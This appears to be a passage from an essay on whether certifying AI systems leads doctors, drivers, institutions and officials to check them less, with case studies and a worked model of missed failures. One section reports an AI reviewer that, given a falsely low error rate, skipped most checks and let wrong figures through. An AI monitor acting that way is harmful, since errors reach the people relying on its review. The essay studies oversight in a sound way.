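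*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result in a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, whose accuracy fell significantly below their baseline when the AI was wrong. According to the review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10% or less. The review also reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for checking in medicine, where the cases that are hardest to verify are often those where a second opinion would be most useful.

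It also matters when doctors see the AI's answer. DHInsights describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosed images of skin lesions, sometimes with an AI prediction alone and sometimes with a written explanation from a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in what appears to be the same study, both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. The researchers hadn't expected such a clear effect in experienced clinicians. Software that sorts a worklist shows its verdict before the radiologist opens the scan, which is the order that led to more deference.

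A randomised trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, comes closer to the subject of approval. It gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated the recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

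The benchmark score, one of the two parts of this intervention, resembles an approval because it reports a test result. But everyone who saw the score also saw the traffic lights, so the trial can't separate their effects. The lights showed doctors which answers to doubt, which a benchmark score can't do. It's quite possible that the score alone would have had no effect, or would have made the doctors trust the wrong answers more.

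Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care. Researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is less compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content than the paper claims, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors. The comparison can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

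The error rates are the biggest obstacle to applying these studies to an approved product. The two ChatGPT trials planted errors in half the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Software that failed so often would be unlikely to pass a serious assessment. Frequent errors give doctors more chances to become suspicious, so the experiments may understate how readily people accept a rare error. But mistakes on written cases harm no real patients, which may make participants less careful than they are at work. Six cases in 75 minutes are also far too few to show how monitoring changes over months.

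### A month in a partly automated car

Cars provide better evidence on change over time. Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave 20 volunteers a car for a month and filmed them. Ten of the cars could both steer within the lane and control their speed. Their drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning.

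This study was small, and it recorded inattention, not crashes. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, it doesn't establish that the drivers looked away too much, though taking both hands off the wheel of a car that needs supervision is hard to defend as an efficient use of attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which took part in that research, followed 14 drivers of a Tesla in a later study, published in 2024. Some of them adapted to the car's reminders to pay attention, much as drivers adapt to better brakes, by responding quickly to each reminder and then going back to what they had been doing.

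### Approval comes before experience

Approval, such as a certificate, can reduce checking before people have seen any output, whereas complacency develops only after the system has seemed to work for a while. Complacency took about 20 minutes to develop in the 1993 experiment and weeks in the cars.

If people stop checking a reliable system within weeks anyway, approval might matter less, because it only makes them stop sooner. The extra harm is then limited to failures they would have caught in those weeks. Those weeks could still be important, because a hospital's first month with new software is when it would discover that the software works badly with the hospital's scanners.

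Approval could do more lasting damage if it prevented people from learning how often the system fails. In the previous section's example, checking was worthwhile as long as the user thought that more than about 1.3% of outputs were wrong. Suppose the true figure is 2%. If the system has no certificate, the user starts out as if she had already seen one error in 20 outputs, so she estimates an error rate of 5% and checks. If her checks reveal whether each output was right, then after another 980 outputs she has seen about 20 more errors. Her estimate is now 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%, which is close to the true rate and high enough that she keeps checking.

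Now suppose a certificate makes the user start as if she had seen one error in 200 outputs. She estimates an error rate of 0.5%, so checking doesn't seem worth the time. Because she doesn't check, nothing corrects her estimate. Without the certificate, she would reason the same way, but she would check outputs and gather evidence that could show her estimate was wrong.

If her employer required the user with the certificate to check every output, she would need to check about 250 before her estimate of the error rate rose above 1.3%. By then she would have found around five errors and would want to keep checking anyway. The trap therefore depends on her being free to stop early. It also depends on errors staying hidden from people who don't check, as a missed tumour may.

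The certificate makes much less difference when failures are very rare. A doctor in the German mammography study could have checked every examination tagged "normal" for months without finding a missed cancer. Even without the certificate, her own experience would hardly have corrected her estimate of how often the product failed, and she would have needed figures from many hospitals.

Even when people see a system's outputs, they don't always learn from them. In Peters and Scharlau's study, participants' trust rose and their distrust fell after the AI's advice got worse, regardless of which instruction they had read. The researchers had expected trust to fall. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The 65 who became more accurate and the 26 who became less accurate both rated the AI as more influential than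 the other students did, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether it had misled them.

It is therefore plausible that approval delays this learning, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. In the CHI 2026 bacteria experiment, the certificate's direct effect faded within one session. This is evidence against a delay, but one session can't show what happens over months of work. A direct test could use something like the 1993 simulator. Researchers would tell a random half of the participants that the computer was certified, give everyone the same computer for several sessions, and record how often each person looked at the gauges. If the participants told about the certification looked less often at first and the gap then closed, experience would have corrected the certificate's effect. A gap that persisted after the computer had begun to fail would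 mean that approval had delayed the learning.

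## How deployers and officials come to rely on someone else's approval

Users may check an AI system less because they feel safe with it or because it has worked for weeks. Organisations can also check less without anyone becoming less attentive. The managers of the hospital in the first section could doubt the software as much as ever and still take its "normal" scans off the worklist, because the certificate changes what they gain from having them reread.

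Approval changes who gets the blame. If a certified product misses a tumour, the managers who bought it can point to the assessor, whereas they would have to explain why they bought an uncertified one. Testing the software themselves might leave them worse off, since a test could put a weakness on record that they then failed to fix. Laws that protect compliant companies from lawsuits would add to the incentive to rely on the certificate.

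Checking also takes staff time, and a certificate gives managers a respectable reason to move a radiologist from rereading the normal scans to other work. The rereading can therefore stop even if she hasn't become complacent.

Purchasing rules can have a similar effect. If the rules require software to have a certificate, a buyer who has seen the certificate has done her job. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* gives the example of SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect their customers' data. No law required it, but it became compulsory in practice as large companies began to demand it from suppliers. The paper presents this as a success, and the standard probably did push many suppliers to improve. But a buyer who used to question suppliers about their security may now ask only for the audit report.

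When several organisations share the checking, each can also assume that another has done it. An assessor may expect the hospital to test the software on its own X-ray machine, while the hospital thinks the assessment already covered that.

### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure.

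Sagan described three ways in which adding guards can backfire. The usual argument for adding a second guard is that if one misses half of all intruders, two will miss only a quarter. This assumes that their mistakes are independent and that neither affects how the other works.

The first is a *common-mode error*, a single fault that makes every component fail. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but each added engine is another that could catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, a guard added at a nuclear site could secretly work for the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

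When many organisations rely on the same approval, any mistake in the assessment behind it affects all of them. Suppose 200 hospitals buy a product with a fault that the assessor overlooked, and all of them rely on the certificate. None of them knows about the fault, but if each had tested the product itself, some would probably have found it and warned the others.

Sagan's second mechanism is *social shirking*, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates it with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, and thinks fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding it. He may be right, but the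 crash is weak evidence, because nobody knows what ten reviewers would have found, and the hundred may all have trusted the same faulty drawing, which would be a common-mode error.

The third mechanism is *overcompensation*, which is risk compensation by an organisation. Managers who think a site is well guarded may open more dangerous facilities or run the existing ones harder. A hospital that has bought certified software for one kind of scan might use it for other kinds.

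These mechanisms can reduce the benefit of an extra guard without making the site less safe, so it matters how strong they are. If each of *n* guards stops an intruder with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard stops 75% of intruders, and every added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards, at 60% each, stop 84% of intruders. Four guards, at 30% each, stop only 76%, and six guards stop nobody.

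In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) shows how much this depends on measuring the drop in effectiveness in percentage points. If each added guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, five guards stop about 92% of intruders, and larger forces get worse only slowly. Bunn finds this version more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. He notes that nobody has published data on how strong the effects are, and that Sagan didn't advise against hiring more guards.

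Bunn also points out that extra guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might fight if they had enough colleagues. An assessment could likewise improve a hospital's own checks. If the assessor reports that the software performs poorly on images from older machines, the radiologists can check those images more carefully.

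Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Only the common-mode error reduced security on its own. Shirking was a waste of guards and made the common-mode error worse. Overcompensation left the site close to the point where a common-mode error could do serious damage.

The result for shirking depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that guards never drop below 55% of their normal effectiveness, so enough extra guards can always make up for the shirking. But a small increase can backfire even under this assumption. In a force 20% larger than necessary, each guard works at 70% effectiveness, so the force has 1.2 × 0.7 = 84% of the strength it would have with the right number of guards.

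### Levees and flood insurance

In American flood policy, an approval can change what the law requires. Under the National Flood Insurance Program, the government maps land as high-risk if it has at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year. People who buy a house there with a federally backed mortgage have to insure it against floods, and builders have to raise new houses above the expected water level. If a levee is accredited as able to hold back a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, known as a 100-year flood, the land behind it is no longer mapped as high-risk and both requirements end.

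A larger flood can still come over the levee. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Levees can also break in smaller floods. FEMA, which runs the insurance programme, tells estate agents and lenders in *Be an Informed Resource* that the hazard is "just reduced, not removed".

Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands “protected” by 100-year levees*, surveyed households in a new housing development in Stockton, California. The development was behind a 100-year levee, and most of its land lay at or below sea level. Of the 114 households that replied, 65% thought their risk of flooding was low or zero. Most respondents had a university degree, so a lack of education doesn't explain their answers.

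The accreditation may not explain them either. The researchers didn't survey a similar neighbourhood with an unaccredited levee, and fewer than a quarter of the households they contacted replied. Only 39% of respondents were confident or very confident that the levee would protect them. Almost none had any experience of floods, and people without that experience often underestimate the danger even where there is no levee.

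Officials relied on approvals too. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Levees Within the National Flood Insurance Program*, the programme at first accepted many levees without inspecting them, because the federal government had built them or because they had already survived a large flood. In 1985 FEMA set engineering standards for levees, but it didn't re-examine the ones it had already accepted or require regular inspections.

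A federal committee reported in 2006 that many levees on the maps had never been assessed against these standards. It also found that levees weaken through erosion, burrowing animals and poor maintenance, and that nobody had the job of regularly confirming that an accredited levee still qualified. FEMA relied on certificates from other government agencies or from the communities that wanted accreditation, rather than certifying levees itself, and these communities often had to hire engineering firms to do the assessment. A homeowner who trusted the map could therefore be relying, through FEMA and the community, on an engineering firm's assessment.

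This is good evidence that officials relied on approvals without checking them, but it doesn't show that they checked less than before. Many of these levees had never been properly inspected, so officials had little checking to cut back. Insurance and house-raising did decline, but that was because the rules no longer required them, regardless of how safe residents thought they were.

Accreditation also gave people a reason to oppose later checks. On August 22, 2005, a week before Hurricane Katrina, FEMA told its staff to check accredited levees against the standards when updating flood maps. Levee owners and communities objected strongly because people living behind a levee that lost its accreditation would have to buy flood insurance. The following year, FEMA gave owners up to two years to find missing documents and treated the levees as accredited in the meantime.

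The communities' argument had merit, because FEMA's maps treated a levee that fell just short of the standard as if it didn't exist, even though it would still hold back many floods. The all-or-nothing rule also distorted what communities built. As early as 1980, officials worried that communities were building levees to exactly the 100-year standard just to get their land out of the high-risk zone, although engineers considered that standard too low for cities.

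### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks combined thousands of mortgages into securities and paid a credit rating agency to grade them. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, writes that when an agency hesitated to give a security AAA, the safest grade, the bank took its business to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were government-recognised, but any penalty for bad ratings would come years later, while an agency that was too strict lost customers immediately.

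The main evidence that investors failed to check is the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis. The commission found that investors often relied blindly on credit ratings. The rating agency Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and it later downgraded 83% of those from 2006.

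Rules gave investors good reasons not to look beyond a security's rating. A bank needed less capital if it held highly rated securities, and some funds could buy nothing else. A fund manager who investigated a AAA security and rejected it as too risky would earn less than her competitors while the boom lasted. If she bought it and it failed, she could say that she had followed the rules and that everyone else had bought it too.

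But it isn't clear that the ratings made investors check less. Few investors could have examined thousands of mortgages themselves, and many would probably not have bought the securities without a rating. The ratings may therefore have done most of their damage by attracting people who had never been able to check. An AI certificate might likewise persuade a small clinic to buy software that it would otherwise have left to hospitals with their own experts.

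The banks that put the securities together weren't complacent. Scholl thinks they knew about the risk and took advantage of it.

### Hospitals in inspection weeks

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors to each of them every 18 to 36 months without warning. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied whether patients do better during these inspections.

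Researchers compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks between 2008 and 2012 with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks, a difference of about one patient in 550. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference there was 0.38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small.

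The hospitals didn't know when the inspectors would come, so they could hardly have arranged to admit healthier patients that week. The number of admissions didn't change noticeably either.

The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses pay more attention when someone is watching them, but they didn't measure attention. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, reports that they found no change in hospital-acquired infections, pressure ulcers or several other problems that better care should prevent. So it is unclear what the staff did differently. They may have become more careful in general, or hospitals may have put more senior doctors on the wards that week.

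If the researchers are right about attention, accreditation doesn't keep staff as careful as they can be. But we can't tell from the study whether accreditation made them less careful, because all the hospitals were already under the Joint Commission's supervision and there was no group without approval to compare them with. Relief at having passed can't explain the whole result, because half of the comparison weeks came before the inspection.

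Other research is more favourable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 15 studies that linked accreditation to better results for patients, 5 that found no benefit, and none that found harm overall. Some of these studies compared hospitals that met most standards with hospitals that met few. Well-run hospitals may be better both at meeting standards and at treating patients, so the benefit could be smaller than the studies suggest. Still, these results make it hard to argue that accreditation has made hospitals more dangerous.

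### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies, an American company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects, so that people can enter a building without emptying their bags. In 2022 the school district of Utica, New York, spent about $3.7 million on the scanners for 13 schools, according to the BBC. That October, a student carried a knife past a scanner at the district's high school and stabbed another student.

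Evolv told customers about independent tests by a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi. The BBC reported that the centre produced two versions of its results. In the unpublished version, the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 attempts to carry them through, and the public version left this figure out. Evolv also claimed that the British government had tested its technology, but withdrew the claim in 2024 after the BBC questioned it.

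In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Evolv of deceiving customers about how well its scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items. Under the settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The company didn't admit wrongdoing and said the case was about its past marketing. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

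The Utica school district relied on a product that couldn't do what the district needed, but the case doesn't show that staff searched students less carefully because of the claimed tests. Even a bad scanner meant more checking at a school that had no screening before, though it could mean less at one that gave up bag searches or metal detectors. Nobody seems to have counted the searches before and after. Checking in Utica increased once the failure was obvious. According to the FTC, officials made the scanners more sensitive, until half of the alarms were false, and the BBC reports that the high school then replaced them with ordinary metal detectors.

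A district that asked for the test results and got the public version had no way of knowing about the 42%, so it would also be unfair to blame the purchase on carelessness.

### Facial recognition in British policing

In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. The software compares faces with a list of wanted people, and the police choose how similar two faces must be for it to report a match. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups when this threshold was high enough, but at lower thresholds the software was more likely to misidentify Black people.

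Police and ministers have cited these tests to reassure the public that the technology is accurate and fair. The result was real but applied to one product at certain settings. Forces used a different product to search the national police database for faces from sources such as security cameras. In October 2023 Chris Philp, then the policing minister, urged forces to double the number of these searches.

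The Home Office published the laboratory's tests of that second product in December 2025. The testers searched for people who weren't in the database, so any match was a mistake. At one of the lower settings, the software produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women).

These results show that a good test result for one facial recognition system is little evidence of how well another will work, or how well the same system will work at a lower threshold. They don't contradict the tests from 2023, which were of other software.

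Officials had known about the problem for more than a year. According to the *Guardian*, police leaders learned of the laboratory's findings in 2024 and raised the threshold. The higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but it also reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and police leaders restored the lower threshold a month later.

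Police leaders had read the test results and chose the setting that gave them more leads, so complacency does not explain this case. Most of the risk fell on people whom the software might wrongly match with a suspect. Officers are supposed to examine each match before acting on it, but nobody seems to have measured whether the favourable tests made them less careful. Here too, the public evidence shows that police relied on an approval, but it does not show that scrutiny fell.

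The government announced in 2025 that it had bought a replacement, in which independent testing had found no statistically significant bias. This is reassuring if the tests used the same settings that the police will use.

### The dispute over private AI auditors

In 2026 researchers and campaigners argued about whether governments should let private companies approve AI systems. Scholl summarises a proposal by Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom. Under it, a government would decide what results a safe system has to achieve, then license private "independent verification organisations" to judge whether systems achieve them. Developers could choose to take part, and those whose systems passed would be partly protected from lawsuits. A verification organisation that approved bad systems could lose its licence.

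Freedman thinks this would separate the technical facts about a system from political decisions about what to allow. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* reports that in June 2026 the governor of Connecticut signed a law setting up a pilot programme for such organisations.

The paper also makes the most detailed case for independent certification. It argues that a company that spends heavily on safety can't currently prove it to buyers, because a careless competitor can use the same marketing language. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the American term for bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad distrust every seller's claims, so the careful company can't charge more for its care and has little reason to continue.

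Investors have the same difficulty. In a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with better AI practices were likely to be more successful, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Asking companies to publish more would not solve the problem, according to the paper. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about their systems' weaknesses, because disclosing them helps competitors and anyone who wants to sue. Nobody verifies voluntary disclosures, so buyers have limited reason to believe them.

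Scholl calls the plan for licensed auditors "catastrophically flawed". He expects the auditors to behave as the rating agencies did. Developers would choose and pay them, so an auditor that did more than the minimum would be slower and more expensive and would lose business.

Losing a licence may not be much of a threat. Governments have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms, because so few are left. Accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000. (Scholl acknowledges a case on the other side, that of Arthur Andersen, whose customers abandoned it after the Enron scandal.)

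He also doubts that buyers would insist on strict auditors. Someone who buys a building wants the fire inspector to be thorough because her own building might burn down. But if an AI system mostly endangers other people, its buyer may prefer a lenient auditor that lets the developer concentrate on new features.

One remedy is to assign auditors at random, so that developers can't shop around. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors develop better tests. He is probably right that it would weaken competition for customers, but a government could still reward auditors whose approved systems turned out to be safe. Unlike Freedman's version, an earlier version of the idea by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would also let the private regulators impose real penalties on developers.

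The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* accepts that industry can capture certifiers, and says that certifiers should have no conflicts of interest, publish their methods and undergo independent oversight. Scholl doesn't claim that buyers can already tell which systems are safe. A government-licensed auditor could give buyers that information if it were strict, but its approval would mislead them if it were lax.

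The risk of false safety depends on how much checking buyers do now, and neither side presents evidence on that. A small clinic that cannot test a language model loses little checking by relying on a certificate, although the certificate may be what persuades it to buy. A bank with its own team of testers has more to lose, because its managers could use the certificate as a reason to disband the team. Developers might also become less careful. The paper warns that companies tend to treat a minimum standard as the goal, and protection from lawsuits would give them one less reason to look for faults that the auditor didn't ask about.

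## When less checking does more harm than approval prevents

Whether a bank ends up worse off after disbanding its testing team because its software has a certificate depends on how many failures the team used to catch and how many the approval prevented. Nobody seems to have measured both for the same AI system, so the model below uses invented numbers. It shows how large each quantity must be for the lost checks to matter (the argument's third premise) and to outweigh the safety gained (the fourth).

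### Failures that nobody catches

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on a given use, *v* the share of outputs that people check, *d* the chance that a check finds a failure if there is one, and *L* the loss from a failure that nobody finds. People find a share *vd* of the failures, so the average harm per use is

*p*(1 − *vd*)*L*.

Suppose a hospital's software fails in 4% of uses, the staff check 90% of outputs, and a check finds 80% of failures. In 10,000 uses there are 400 failures. The staff find 72% of them (0.9 × 0.8) and miss 112.

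Now suppose the developer halves the failure rate to get the software approved. If the staff respond by checking only 30% of outputs, they find 48 of the 200 remaining failures and miss 152. Patients are worse off, although the software fails half as often. If checking falls only to 70%, the staff miss 88 failures, and patients are better off. The lower failure rate and the reduced checking cancel out when the staff check 55% of outputs.

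People lose 171% of the expected benefit when checking falls to 30%, and 57% when it falls to 70%, by the measure of offset used earlier for airbags. The 171% loss is far above anything the seat-belt studies found, though the Munich taxi drivers seem to have lost about all of the benefit of their brakes.

If checking falls from *v*₀ to *v*₁, approval has to cut the failure rate by at least

*d*(*v*₀ − *v*₁) / (1 − *v*₁*d*)

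to break even. For a fall from 90% to 30%, that is 0.48 / 0.76, or about 63%. If the staff stop checking altogether, the required cut is 72%, which is simply the share of failures they used to catch.

Hurried checks can do the same damage. If staff still open 90% of outputs but find only 27% of the failures in them, they miss as many failures as if they had checked 30% of outputs properly.

### When a check is worth its cost

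As in the earlier example of the two-minute check, a user should check an output if her estimate of *p*, multiplied by *d* × *L*, is greater than the value of the time the check takes.

If users correctly believe that an approved system fails less often, checking less can be right even when more failures get through. Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 80% of failures, and each missed failure causes 100 minutes of extra work. At a failure rate of 4%, a check prevents 3.2 minutes of extra work on average, so it is worth the two minutes. At 2%, it prevents only 1.6 minutes, so it isn't. Over 10,000 uses, a user who checks everything at the 4% rate misses 80 failures and spends 28,000 minutes on checks and failures. A user who checks nothing at the 2% rate misses 200 failures but spends only 20,000 minutes. As Moray and Inagaki argued about monitoring, missed failures alone don't prove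 that anyone checked too little.

Manufacturers have long used approval to decide when to stop checking. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes accepting qualified parts from trusted suppliers without inspection, while inspecting every part from new or untrusted ones. The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed in 1986 that, under certain conditions, it is cheapest to inspect either all the parts or none. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, two of these conditions are that the manufacturer tests the finished product before it leaves and that a defective part makes the product fail that test. If a factory skips an inspection under these conditions, a defective part wastes some work but doesn't reach a customer, whereas a hospital has no such final test for a tumour that the software missed.

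The best amount of checking also depends on how errors spread. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an AI agent should ask the user to confirm its work so far during a task with several steps. Asking too rarely means undoing a lot of work after a mistake, and asking too often wastes the user's time. When each step succeeds at most 70% of the time, the agent in the model asks at nearly every step.

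In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) also lets the length of a check vary. In his main example, an error in a draft takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through. The longer someone has searched without success, the less likely it is that an error remains, and once that chance falls below about 0.85%, further searching isn't worth the time. So a worker with accurate beliefs lets through errors in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI made errors in 10% of them or 5%. Halving the AI's error rate shortens her check from about 12 minutes to 9 and leaves the final quality unchanged, so the reduced checking fully offsets the AI's improvement but does no harm.

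The worker loses much more time when she underestimates the AI's error rate than when she overestimates it. If she thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does, she loses 33.5 minutes per draft, even after counting the time she saves on checking. (This assumes that the AI errs in more than about 8.5% of drafts. The loss is smaller for better systems.) If she thinks it makes ten times as many errors as it does, she loses only seven minutes. An approval that makes a system look safer than it is therefore tends to do more damage than one that makes it look riskier by the same factor.

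Lijo tested how false beliefs affect AI reviewers by having a language model check financial briefs drafted by another model. The instructions stated how many minutes it takes to look up a figure and how many are lost when an error is missed. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told this rate, it caught every wrong figure. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times in the instructions, the lower stated rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

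This comes closest to directly testing how an overly favourable test result affects checking, but the reviewer was a program that used explicit costs to decide, and people may behave differently.

People also weigh their own losses, which can be smaller than their employer's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a better AI system can then lead to worse work. Suppose a worker gets 75% of tasks right without help and is bad at spotting the AI's mistakes. If the AI gets 50% right, she does the work herself. If it improves to 65%, she may decide that the time she saves is worth the extra failures and hand everything over without checking. The share of tasks done correctly then falls to 65%. Approval could also lead to worse work by persuading someone to start using a system. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes that people use the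 system either way.

### Tested and untested failures

So far, we have assumed that all failures are equally harmful. In practice, assessors test for only some kinds of failure, and the kinds they don't test for may be more harmful.

Suppose the hospital's 4% failure rate is made up of two kinds of failure. *Tested* failures, which the assessment looks for, occur in 3% of uses and do one unit of harm each. *Untested* failures occur in 1% of uses and do ten units of harm each. To pass, the developer removes 90% of the tested failures and none of the untested ones. The table shows how many failures go undetected in 10,000 uses if checking finds 80% of each kind.

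| | Tested failures missed | Untested failures missed | All failures missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval, 90% checked | 84 | 28 | 112 | 364 |
| Approval, 90% checked | 8 | 28 | 36 | 288 |
| Approval, 30% checked | 23 | 76 | 99 | 783 |

If approval leads the staff to check only 30% of outputs, missed failures fall from 112 to 99, but the expected loss more than doubles because the staff miss 61 fewer of the common, minor failures and 48 more of the rare, serious ones. A manager who only counted missed failures would wrongly conclude that approval had helped.

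She might think so for a long time, because the count doesn't rise above its old level until checking falls below about 17%, whereas the loss does so below about 81%. Removing the last tested failures wouldn't help much, because at 30% checking the untested ones alone cause a loss of 760.

The same mistake can mislead someone deciding whether to check at all. Approval has cut the number of failures by two thirds, but the remaining failures are more serious on average, so the value of a check has fallen by only 21%. A user who assumes that the mix of failures hasn't changed would think it had fallen by about two thirds. If a check takes effort equivalent to 0.05 units of harm, it is still worth making, because it prevents 0.08 units on average, but that user would put its value at 0.03 and stop checking.

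The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but a count of failures includes only the probability. The oil industry learned this at BP's refinery in Texas City, where explosions and a fire killed 15 people and injured 180 in March 2005. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), BP's executives had thought safety was improving because injury statistics were getting better, while the upkeep and training that prevent explosions got worse. Companies at the time typically tracked slips, trips and falls, as CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains. Since 2021 the industry's standard for safety statistics has required companies to weight incidents by severity. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) also attributes the disaster partly to earlier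 budget cuts, and no certificate seems to have been involved, so the case is evidence that counts can mislead, not evidence about approval.

Crash tests are a clearer case of a product improving mainly where it was tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began rating how well cars protect people when only a front corner hits an obstacle, but it tested only the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side tests of seven small SUVs that had the top rating, "good", for the driver's side. On the passenger side, one would have been rated "good", three "acceptable", two "marginal" and one "poor". In the worst one, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side.

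The institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first because every car has a driver. The passenger's side may not have become any worse, and buyers couldn't have checked it themselves. The SUVs show that a rating can reveal little about untested failures, but they don't show that the rating made anyone less careful.

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that certifiers who check only the accuracy and calibration of an AI model's predictions will miss some kinds of failure. They want certifiers to also examine how the model reaches its decisions.

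### Checks that catch little

The examples above assume that a check finds 80% of failures, which may be much too optimistic. In a simulation reported in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with each error, so the doctors caught 25% to 35% of the errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and three quarters of them considered the drafts safe.

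If a check finds only 30% of failures, approval looks much better. In the first example, halving the failure rate while checking falls from 90% to 30% reduces missed failures from 292 to 182, and cutting the failure rate by about 20% would be enough to break even. In the example with tested and untested failures, the expected loss falls slightly, from 949 to 937. Approval does harm there only if checks find more than about 31% of failures, which is within the range for the doctors.

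This is probably the strongest objection to the argument that approval backfires, because people lose little protection by checking less if their checks caught little to begin with. But it doesn't show that the system is safe. The expected loss of 937 is higher than in any row of the table, and a hospital that learned how little its checks catch might decide not to use the software.

Checks catch more in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. Perhaps this is because someone who has just dictated a sentence can easily tell when the software got it wrong. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A check might therefore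 find most failures of one kind and hardly any of another. In the example with two kinds of failure, if checks find 80% of failures of the tested kind but less than about 10% of the untested kind, approval prevents more harm than the reduced checking causes, even when checking falls to 30%.

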